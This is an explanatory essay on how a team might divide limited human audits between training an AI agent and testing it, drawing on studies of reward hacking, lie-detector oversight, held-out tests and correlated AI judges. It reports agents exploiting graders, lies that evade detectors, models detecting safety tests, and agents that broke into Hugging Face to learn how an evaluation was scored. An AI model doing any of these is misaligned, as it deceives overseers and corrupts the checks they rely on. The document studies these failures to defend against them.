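| 20%, chosen by the probability the model gave its responses | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, chosen by the true effect on training | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by the predicted effect, with doubtful problems dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
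| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

(The scores are averages over six math benchmarks.)

Choosing labels by the model's uncertainty did about as well as choosing them at random, and neither was clearly better than using no true answers. This is probably because a model can be confidently wrong. Choosing the labels that would most change the training signal worked better, at least for the two larger models. Wang and colleagues measure this change as the distance between a group of responses' advantages with the true answer and their advantages without it.

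Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times, so the majority answer, 12, is treated as correct. If 12 is right, replacing it with the true answer changes nothing, and the distance between the old and new advantages is 0. If neither answer is right, the true answer removes a misleading signal, and the distance is about 2.8. If 15 is right, every advantage changes sign, and the distance is about 5.7. A label is therefore most useful when the correct answer appears among the responses but is not the majority answer.

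Computing this distance requires the label, so the researchers trained two small classifiers. One predicts whether the most common answer is right, and training keeps the problems where it probably is right. The other predicts the distance for the remaining problems, and those with the highest predicted distances are labeled. Training ignores the rest, which accounts for part of the improvement, because the other selection methods also did better when the researchers trained only on the labeled problems. But choosing at random among the doubtful problems lowered the scores, so the selection also helped.

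The invented team's grader is a separate model, so its mistakes may differ from those of a majority vote, but the principle still seems useful. An audit helps most where it could reverse the grader's ranking, for example when eight reports on one station name two different valves and the grader ranks the more polished reports higher. It will usually change less when all eight reports name the same valve for the same reasons.

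Another way to choose which responses to audit is to use a lie detector. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognize deceptive responses. A trusted labeler judges the responses it flags, and a cheap, fallible one judges the rest. A reward model trained on both labelers' judgments then supplies the reward.

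With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The lower rate for the larger model is encouraging, since larger models might have been better at exploiting the detector. But even 14% is far more than the 1% of lies that the detector missed in the training data. Training seems to have favored lies that the detector missed, although the detector never directly set the reward.

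False alarms can also use up the audits. When set to catch 90% of lies, the detector flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest responses if it had been trained on data that matched the task. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of the Llama model's honest responses and 43% to 67% of a Qwen model's. If 9,000 of the invented team's 10,000 reports were honest, these rates would mean between 27 and about 6,000 unnecessary audits. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting flagged responses without review, which worked almost as well when false alarms were rare. The test was fairly easy, however, because the conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie.

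A lie detector may also miss wrong reports that involve no lie. An agent that habitually leaves out awkward log entries might show no sign of deception. The team should therefore combine targeted audits with random ones. If the detector flags 300 of the 6,000 passing reports, the team could audit all 300 and a random 5% of the other 5,700, or 585 reports in total. Every passing report would then have a known chance of being audited, which the audit correction requires. In that correction, each wrong report found in the flagged group would count once, and each one found in the random sample would count 20 times.

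These audits all cover passing reports, but a grader that often fails correct work needs some checks on its rejections too. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of a rule-based grader's rejections to a small AI checker, estimates how many were mistakes and adjusts the training update to compensate. When the grader failed correct answers because of their format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the adjustment and 20.4 without it. The method failed in another study, where the reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

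### Keeping the grader up to date

Fixing a grader flaw that an audit reveals can improve every later score, while using the audit's verdict as the reward for one report affects only one training step. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment with leaky Python tests, checking 16 programs per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those wrong rewards. The invented team could similarly use its first 100 audits to find what the grader most often misses, then rewrite the grader's instructions before using the remaining audits to set rewards.

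A repaired grader goes out of date as the agent changes. The judge that researchers had retrained on known tricks still accepted new ones. Retraining did help. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of wrong passes during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell much less, from 168 to 40, so avoiding a few disastrous runs accounted for much of the benefit.

Repeated retraining adds a difficulty because the agent and the grader affect each other's training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this feedback between training a policy and retraining its reward model. In the invented team's case, the grader is retrained on the agent's current reports, and the agent's next reports then depend on what the new grader rewards. If the agent stops using misleading appendices because the grader penalizes them, later batches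 will contain no examples of them. A grader retrained only on those batches might start accepting the appendices again.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for flaws in a fixed reward model before the real agent can find them. They train an attacking model to earn high scores from the reward model without doing good work, while training a detector to recognize the attacker's responses from the reward model's internal activity. They call the detector an "Auditor", but it is a small neural network and no expert takes part. As the attacker learns to evade the detector, the detector learns to catch its new tricks. They also store past attacks that were hard to detect, which keeps the detector from forgetting old ones.

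When the real policy trains, the detector's confidence that a response is genuine, raised to a power of 2 or 3, multiplies the reward. Genuine high-scoring responses got an average confidence of 0.89, and exploits got 0.21. Squaring these gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so genuine work keeps most of its reward and exploits lose nearly all of theirs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed | Cheated on coding tests |
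|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once on the attacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the detector | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues explain the gap between the last two rows by saying that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the detector keeps checking throughout training. But the detector also stays fixed while the real policy trains, so it is no more up to date than the retrained reward model. A better explanation may be that the detector uses more information. Genuine responses and exploits got almost the same scores from the reward model, 0.91 and 0.89, but the reward model's internal activity separated them well. It is still unknown how long a fixed detector would keep working in a much longer run.

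The detector also depends on the human preferences behind the reward model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss problems caused by those preferences. If the team's auditors had preferred reports without awkward log entries, a detector built from their verdicts would probably classify such reports as genuine.

The team could use the general approach without building an attacking model. If it has 500 audits for training and five rounds of training, it could use 100 audits in each round instead of all 500 at the start. After each round, it would update the grader with the new verdicts and test the grader on every trick from earlier rounds, including those the agent no longer uses. A program can rerun those old tests, so the audits can go to new reports.

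## Train on the labels or hold them back

If the hypothetical team trains on an audit, it can't also use that audit to check the resulting agent. Training on more audits may produce a better agent, but it leaves fewer for recognizing a bad one. Which matters more depends on how often training would produce a good agent without those audits, and on how well the audits separate good agents from bad ones.

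### Discarding agents that fail a test

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used a simple numerical example to argue for holding labels back. In it, a team has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* agent, one with the aims its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned agents pass and 90% of misaligned agents fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change to the parameters of a failing misaligned agent would make it pass.

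The team could leave the test out of training, run it at the end and discard any agent that fails. Out of 100 ideas, ten produce aligned agents, and nine of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned agents, and nine of those pass too. So 18 agents pass, and half of them are aligned.

The team could instead penalize agents during training for failing the test. MacDermott expects that almost every misaligned agent would then learn to pass while staying misaligned. The chance that a passing agent is aligned would therefore be about 10%, the same as before the test. The 50% follows from the numbers, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% rests on a judgment about the effect of training.

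MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works well, since most people who can do that on the spot speak French. But if a poster offers the money to anyone who can say the sentence at the next corner, the test works badly because people who don't speak French will look it up.

Holding the test back takes about 5.6 complete training runs for each passing agent, though, because only 18% of runs pass. Half of the passing agents are still misaligned. The method also works poorly when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned agents are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing agent has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

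A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With two tests as good as MacDermott's, about eight aligned agents and one misaligned agent out of 100 would pass both, so 90% of the passing agents would be aligned. Two panels of engineers who both skip the maintenance logs would fall well short of that, because they would miss the same problems.

### When training on the test is better

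A reply to MacDermott points out that training on a test can also change how many agents are aligned in the first place. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds that a passing agent is aligned = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that an aligned agent passes divided by the chance that a misaligned one does. In MacDermott's example, the odds that the agent is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 1 after a pass, or a 50% chance that the agent is aligned.

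Training on the test may raise the odds before the test and lower the ratio. The last two rows of this table use invented numbers to show that the result can go either way:

| How the team uses the test | Agents that are aligned | Likelihood ratio | Passing agents that are aligned | Runs per passing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it back | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Trains on it, and every agent learns to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1.0 |
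| Trains on it, and many more agents become aligned | 40% | 2 | 57% | 1.6 |
| Trains on it, and a few more agents become aligned | 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5 |

(The last column assumes that 90% of aligned agents pass, except in the second row.)

In the third row, training on the test gives a slightly better result than holding it back and needs less than a third as many runs. In the fourth, the agents improve too little to make up for the weaker test. Training on the test is better only if the odds that an agent is aligned rise by a larger factor than the ratio falls. For example, if the ratio falls from 9 to 2, the share of aligned agents has to rise from 10% to more than 33%.

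Training on a test can even make misaligned agents more likely to pass it than aligned ones. For example, if a team rewards agents for confessing few mistakes, an aligned agent will still confess some, but a misaligned one can learn never to confess any.

The reply also questions MacDermott's 10%. Even if a small change would let a misaligned agent pass, training won't necessarily make that change, because the rest of the reward may push harder in another direction, or a small change might also be enough to make the agent aligned. Timing also matters, since a penalty early in training might shape an agent's aims while it's still too weak to fool anyone, but the same penalty later might only teach it to pretend.

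Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, proposes experiments to test a related hypothesis, that a model's inclinations change faster than its abilities. If so, an agent that auditors catch cheating might lose the inclination to cheat before it learns to hide the cheating.

### Ideas that fail together

MacDermott treats each idea as having an independent 10% chance of working. But a team's ideas usually come from the same few people and use similar models and data, so perhaps either most of the ideas work or none do.

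Suppose there's a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it's hard and none of them do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and an agent that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a team that keeps trying until an agent passes will eventually get one even if alignment is hard, and that agent will be misaligned. The team's overall chance of getting an aligned agent is only 18%. If the first five agents fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 6%, because five failures are strong evidence that alignment is hard. The team should therefore trust a pass less after each failure.

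Many teams can't afford repeated training runs. If each run has an 18% chance of producing an agent that passes, there is a 37% chance that none of five runs will produce one, and a 67% chance that neither of two runs will. A team that would then release a failed agent gains little from holding the test back, and should care more about the share of its runs that produce aligned agents. There is much more reason to hold the test back if the team is willing to release nothing when every agent fails.

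The reply suggests running a good test on agents that the team plans to throw away. The invented team could train ten small agents with each of two methods. If two pass with one method and seven with the other, and the test is as accurate as MacDermott's, then roughly 13% of agents from the first method and 75% from the second are aligned. The team would use the second method for its expensive run, and if that agent passed too, it would have about a 96% chance of being aligned. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and a method that works on small agents may not work on large ones. Still, the team learns which methods to avoid, and it doesn't have to train its final agent on the test.

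### The same detector as reward and as test

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment that produced both of the outcomes in this debate. Hollinsworth and colleagues later scaled it up. The experiment used 65,000 invented conversations in which a model knows an awkward fact. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

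Cundy and Gleave trained the detector for a Llama model on trusted labels from 5% of the conversations. For the other conversations, they simulated cheap labelers who valued a lie the detector missed at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. For group relative policy optimization, they trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the policy. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the preferences without a reward model.

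| Lies the detector caught | Training method | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Group relative policy optimization | 8% |
| 57% | Group relative policy optimization | 93% |
| 82% | Direct preference optimization | 15% |

(Direct preference optimization learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the policy never gets to try out its own lies.)

Some policies became honest even though undetected lies earned the most in every case. A strong KL penalty helped by keeping the policy close to its starting point, which was mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave also think that when the detector was accurate, undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn that they earned more. They warn that larger reward models might need fewer examples to learn this, although Hollinsworth and colleagues found less undetected deception in larger models.

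Afterwards, the detector was a poor test of the policies it had helped to train. Almost all of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the threshold used in training, so a developer who relied on that threshold would have seen few alarms from either the deceptive policy or the honest one. Many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers, and a stricter threshold would have caught some of them, but with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave could tell the two policies apart because they also had GPT-4o check the answers, and for this reason they recommend keeping some monitoring out of training.

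### Labels that teach and labels that test

Training on some audits mainly teaches the agent the task. If a new agent never compares the logs with the sensor data, and the cheap grader gives the same score either way, training on audits that reward the comparison makes good reports more common. Moya and colleagues showed that the grader's own record can't replace these audits.

If the agent already knows how to write a good report, the team may be more worried about whether it will do so when nobody is checking. Training on more audits does little to make that more likely, because an agent that aims for correct reports and one that aims for approval both do well on audits. The training also gives the agent more practice at pleasing auditors.

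But holding those audits back doesn't help much either. If both kinds of agent pass 90% of ordinary audits, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the team couldn't tell the agents apart even with a thousand held-back audits. It needs reports on which the two aims lead to different work. It could audit requests that look too minor for anyone to check, or have other engineers look for faults that the usual auditors miss. If agents that aim for approval pass only 30% of the time under those conditions, while the others still pass 90%, the ratio rises to 3.

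The same distinction applies to outcome checks. Old cases with known faults are good for training because the team can check a diagnosis against the answer immediately. A report that a station has held pressure for six months comes too late to be a good reward, but it makes a good test, and the team loses almost nothing by holding it back. The test would evaluate an older version of the agent, but it would also show whether the auditors had judged that version's reports correctly.

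This also shows how one source can be used for both training and checking. Old cases and new repairs both rely on what actually happened, but they involve different work and go wrong in different ways. An old record might name the wrong valve, while a station might hold pressure for reasons unrelated to the repair. Learning the quirks of old records therefore doesn't help an agent pass when engineers check the pressure after a new repair.

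The same engineers could also grade valve reports for training and leak reports for testing, provided they make different mistakes on the two. If they skip the logs in both, an agent that has learned to leave out awkward entries will do the same in the leak reports, and the engineers won't notice. An agent that aims to win approval would also keep that aim across both tasks. For example, the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit 47 errors also exploited five that had never earned it any reward. Splitting the tasks therefore protects better against narrow tricks than against a wrong aim.

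A safer split holds back labels from a source not used in training. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a project in which an AI agent proposes ways to fix alignment failures. For each failure, the agent tries to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hide one more from it. For example, the benchmarks for harmful requests disguise the requests in three different ways, so a fix that works against only one disguise won't score well. The invented team could copy this by training on verdicts from a few auditors with different habits and holding back another auditor's.

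### A source that never enters training

Some AI safety researchers take the stricter position that developers should keep at least one source of evidence, and anything similar to it, completely out of training. Otherwise, developers can't tell whether good results mean that the agent is good or that it has learned to look good.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows why similarity matters. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes models behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the standard test for this misbehavior, the bad answers almost disappeared. But when the model got instructions like those in the original coding data, it still gave a substantial number of bad answers to two of the eight test questions. The repair had apparently improved behavior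 more on the standard test than elsewhere, so passing that test became weaker evidence of good behavior in general.

For the invented team, "similar" would include audits by colleagues who use the same checklist, an AI judge trained on the auditors' explanations, and any change someone makes to the grader's instructions after reading the held-back verdicts.

One reasonable objection to holding labels back is that an agent may behave badly in important situations because its developers never trained it on anything like them. Another is that if a team has enough different sources of labels, training on all of them might work, because honest work could be the easiest way to satisfy them all at once. That's plausible, but a team that had trained on every source would have no good way to find out whether it had worked. So it seems sensible to keep at least a small reserve, even for a team that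 is optimistic about training on the rest.

### Dividing the 1,000 audits

The team can train on some audits and hold back the rest. If training raises the share of good agents from 10% to 40%, and the held-back audits keep a likelihood ratio of 9, then 86% of passing agents will be good. That is higher than any row in the earlier table, but it requires that the agent hasn't learned the blind spots of whoever does the held-back audits. If the ratio falls to 2, the result is 57% again.

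The training share is the hardest to set. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many audits it takes to stop a hack that has already spread. They used a small Qwen model that had learned to pass programming problems by supplying its own tests, and did so in about 24% of its responses. Each run had 10,240 more responses, about as many as one of the invented team's rounds. The problems' real tests served as the audits.

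The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the best method started with the problems where the fewest responses passed. An undetected hack gets the largest advantage on those problems, 3.75 if it's the only response to pass and about 1 if eight pass. When an audit caught a hack, the penalty set its reward below that of an ordinary failure, by the same amount that a pass is above it.

| Passing responses audited | Audits used | Hacks at the end of training |
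|---|---|---|
| 33%, in random order | 2,450 to 2,710 | 36% to 52% |
| 33%, fewest passes first | 1,310 to 1,390 | 0% to 0.2% |
| 20%, fewest passes first | About 850 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 10%, fewest passes first | Roughly 800 (an estimate) | 40% to 45% |
| 10%, fewest passes first, with corrections about three times as strong | About 450 | 0.04% |

Auditing 10% of passes without the stronger corrections failed, yet it probably used almost as many audits as auditing 20%, because the hacks kept passing and there were always more passes to audit. Auditing too small a share of passes can therefore waste most of the audits. The team should either use enough audits in training to stop a hack quickly or use them for something else.

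These results suggest a minimum of 450 to 850 audits, and the low figure comes from a single run. The invented team might need fewer, because its hacks start out rarer, or more, because human auditors make mistakes. Li and colleagues treated their stronger check as reliable but warn that a policy would move toward any blind spots in that check. They didn't test whether hacking returns in longer runs.

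A reasonable starting plan is:

- **100 audits before training.** The ten pairs of reports take 20 audits. The rest go to the flaws those pairs revealed and to finding out what the cheap grader misses.
- **500 audits for training.** This is a little above the lower estimate. The team would use some in each round to find new flaws in the grader and save most of them for any trick that starts to spread.
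- **300 held-back audits.** A batch of 100 can tell a hacked share of 10% from one of 20% about 92% of the time, which makes it about as good as MacDermott's test. Three batches allow two checks during training and one at the end.
- **100 audits from a source that never enters training.** Different engineers diagnose each fault from the logs before they read the agent's report. Half the reports are for requests that look likely to get an audit, and half are for ones that look too minor. That's enough to reveal only a large difference, such as 10% of reports being wrong in one half and 30% in the other.

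Several assumptions could change this plan:

| If this is true | Before training | Training | Held back | Never in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 100 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| The agent can't exploit the grader's errors | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| A trick has already spread, and stronger corrections don't work | 50 | 850 | 0 | 100 |
| The team has hundreds of old cases with known faults | 100 | 100 | 500 | 300 |
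| The team will release the agent whatever the checks show | 100 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

If the agent can't exploit the grader's errors, the team can save $100,000 by leaving 500 audits unused. It would still need the held-back audits, because it could be wrong about whether the agent can exploit those errors. If a trick has already spread and stronger corrections don't work, stopping it takes nearly the whole supply of audits, and the team has to rely on a single check at the end.

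Old cases would help the most. The team can use them for much of the training, which leaves more audits for questions that can't be settled from old records, such as whether the agent still writes careful reports when it expects nobody to read them closely. The team should therefore search its archives before it decides how to use its audits.

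## Keeping held-out labels informative and acting on what they show

The hypothetical team has 300 held-out audits and another 100 from engineers whose verdicts never enter training. The agent can't train on these labels directly, but they can still lose their value. The people who supply them may make the same mistakes as the training auditors. The team may consult them so often that it chooses versions of the agent that passed by luck. The agent may also recognize a test or find out how the team grades it.

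### Judges that make the same mistakes

A held-out source helps only if it is right in cases where the training source is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make mistakes on the same items. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

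For every two judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both judges always fail on the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

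Agreement among such judges is much weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated mistakes of any pair, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their mistakes more alike.

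Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were equivalent to 2.0. Nobody has yet measured this for judges of long reports or other agent work. Ten human labelers were equivalent to roughly four to six independent votes, so people share mistakes too, though apparently fewer.

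Suppose the invented team's training auditors and held-out auditors each miss 20% of wrong reports. Training pushes the agent toward the wrong reports that the training auditors miss, so the held-out auditors need to catch those. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, the held-out auditors will catch 80% of those reports. If the groups' mistakes are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the held-out auditors will catch only about 49%. If both groups skip the maintenance logs, the held-out auditors will catch almost none of the reports with missing log entries, much as the gold judge approved the refusals that had fooled a smaller judge.

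The team can't measure this correlation precisely, because Kohli's estimates stabilized only after about 200 items. But it can give both groups the same dozen damaged reports and see which flaws both miss. If both groups approve the reports with missing log entries, the held-out auditors should start reading the logs before the report.

### Choosing between runs with the same test

Suppose the team also sets aside 100 old cases with known faults. A program can compare the agent's diagnosis with the fault that engineers found, so testing another version takes little effort. The team tries 20 training recipes and keeps the version with the highest score. If all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, the winner will score about 87% on average. On new cases it will score about 80%. The team never used these labels to set the reward, but it still optimized against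 them by using them to pick the winner.

Testing the winner on new cases solves this simple version of the problem, but the problem gets worse when each result guides the next attempt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 20,000 data points, half for training and half held out. Each point had 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves because the analyst had used both to choose the features.

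Dwork and colleagues' solution, which they call a reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. Each time the analyst asks how well something works, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they are close.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
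4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, which makes the held-out data harder to infer from its answers. With a threshold of 4 percentage points, the algorithm prevented the false result in the simulation. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the answers need correcting.

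The invented team has far too few labels to get that guarantee. The formula in the proof requires more than a million labels for 20 questions, one correction, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their simulation worked with looser settings, but it still used 10,000 held-out labels.

The team can still apply the principle of revealing as little as possible. Suppose it tells the people who run training only whether each version passed, and retires the test after a second failure. Ten pass-or-fail results could form 1,024 sequences, but only 11 contain at most one failure. The earlier results determine which version the team builds next, so fewer possible sequences mean fewer chances of building one that passes by luck. The chance that the next result misleads the team is at most 11 times what it would be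 with a new test, instead of at most 1,024 times.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, compared hiding a test's scores with revealing them. Their agents improve by rewriting a program and don't change the model's parameters. In each of ten rounds, a language model revised a program that plays the video game Breakout, along with its own tests for that program. A hidden test then compared the new program with the current one and rejected it if it was clearly worse. A separate evaluation measured these final game scores, averaged over three runs:

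| Model | No hidden test | Hidden test, model told only "accept" or "reject" | Hidden test, model shown the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with the hidden test than without it. The models' own tests had been little help, because they scored programs between 0.77 and 1.00 out of 1 even when the programs played badly. Revealing the hidden test's scores removed some of the benefit for five of the six models. But results varied a lot between runs, especially for Doubao, so the case for having a hidden test is stronger than the case for hiding its scores.

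### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a result suggesting that it may be safe to reward an agent for improving on a test if the test stays hidden. The reward at each step is the fall in the model's error on a fixed set of cases that it can't inspect or change. If the error goes from 2.0 to 1.5 and then back up to 1.8, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.3, which add up to the overall improvement of 0.2. The model therefore can't keep earning reward without getting better at the audit.

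The negative rewards for declines are essential. Without them, a model could earn reward forever by repeatedly forgetting something and learning it again.

A real audit has a limited number of cases, so its result can differ from the model's error on all cases of that kind. Mittal and Gupta prove that

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest such difference for any version of the model that training could produce. For 20 versions fixed in advance and 100 pass-or-fail cases, their formula puts 2Δ at about 37 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases, it is about 12 points. But training can turn a neural network into vastly more than 20 versions, and if some of those can memorize the audit, the bound guarantees nothing. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a small audit set, its error on that set fell by 2.39 while its error on new cases rose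 by 1.50.

Seeing only the scores can be enough to overfit. In another experiment, an attacker made 8,000 queries about a 200-item audit and beat the 2Δ threshold in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores prevented this, and so did drawing a fresh subset of cases for each query.

For the invented team, the bigger problem is that "true improvement" here means improvement by the audit's own standard on all cases of the same kind. If the auditors never open the logs, an agent that leaves out awkward entries gets better by that standard. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result doesn't show that an audit covers everything its users care about. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep negative rewards and limit feedback, but not to put held-back audits into the reward.

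### Tests that the agent recognizes

An agent that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only then. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests too.

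Audits mislead the team when the agent suspects a test much more often during audits than during real work, but a high rate of suspicion alone doesn't make them useless. Suppose the pumping-station agent cheats in 10% of reports when it doesn't suspect a test, and never cheats when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of audited cases, the auditors will find cheating in only 0.4% of them, and a batch of 100 audits has a 33% chance of including any. If the agent is equally suspicious during real work, it will cheat in 0.4% of real reports too, and the audits will have measured its behavior correctly.

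The team could compare the two by reading the agent's written reasoning in both settings, but that reasoning may not mention every suspicion. The AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of models indicates that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

A better approach is to remove the difference between tests and real work. The team can let the agent finish its reports for real clients, then choose at random which ones to audit. Because the choice comes after the work, nothing in a request can reveal whether its report will be audited. Invented requests and old cases are riskier, since an out-of-date sensor model or a tool that responds oddly could reveal the test. The agent may still guess that some requests are too minor for anyone to check, so the random sample has to include those.

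### Agents that learn how they are graded

Even if every test case is new, an agent that knows the grading method can tailor what it writes to that method without knowing the answers. For example, an agent that found the auditors' checklist would know that the auditors don't open the logs.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A team that protects only the answer key would leave information about the scoring method exposed, which is apparently what those agents wanted most.

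The invented team should therefore keep the checklist, the sampling rule and past verdicts on a system that the agent can't reach. Ordinary work can also leak them, as when an engineer attaches an audit form to a maintenance record that the agent may read while diagnosing the next fault. Once the team finds a leak, it should treat later results from that method as weaker evidence, even if the agent's behavior hasn't visibly changed.

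### How many audits it takes to find cheating

Even a perfect auditor can miss rare cheating because it doesn't appear in the sample. If an agent cheats in a fraction r of its reports, and auditors recognize a fraction c of that cheating, the chance of finding at least one case in n random audits is:

1 − (1 − r × c)ⁿ

The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

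| Reports with cheating | Auditors recognize all of it | Agent fools the auditors 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

At a rate of 1%, the team would need almost all of its 300 held-back audits for one check. If training has taught the agent to fool the auditors 60% of the time, the team would need 748 audits, close to its entire original supply.

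The plan divides those audits into three batches of 100. If 1% of reports involve cheating, auditors have a 63% chance of finding at least one case in a batch, or 33% if the agent fools them 60% of the time. If they find none, the cheating rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 7% if the agent fools them that often. Both limits apply only to the kinds of request in the sample.

An inexpensive screen can reduce the number of audits needed to find cheating. Suppose an AI model that played no part in training flags 5% of reports as suspicious, and those include 80% of the reports that contain cheating. If 1% of all reports contain cheating, then 16% of the flagged ones do, and 18 audits of flagged reports have a 95% chance of finding a case. The team still needs random audits to find cheating that the screen can't recognize.

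Small declines in quality are even harder to detect than rare cheating. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% good reports to 75%, the team would need about 1,100 audits of each version. The team can do better by having auditors compare an old and a new report on the same request, without knowing which is which, because this removes much of the variation between easy and hard requests.

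### Warning signs during training

With only two checks during training, the team needs other evidence to decide when to use them. The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while a trusted score stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a trusted reward beside the training reward. A check every 500 steps would have come too late in two cases from their survey. In one run, where a model's most common answer counted as correct, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, five of ten runs with a flawed judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took over within about 170 steps.

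Averages can also hide damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The invented team should therefore record results separately for each kind of fault, since better valve reports could offset worse leak reports in the average.

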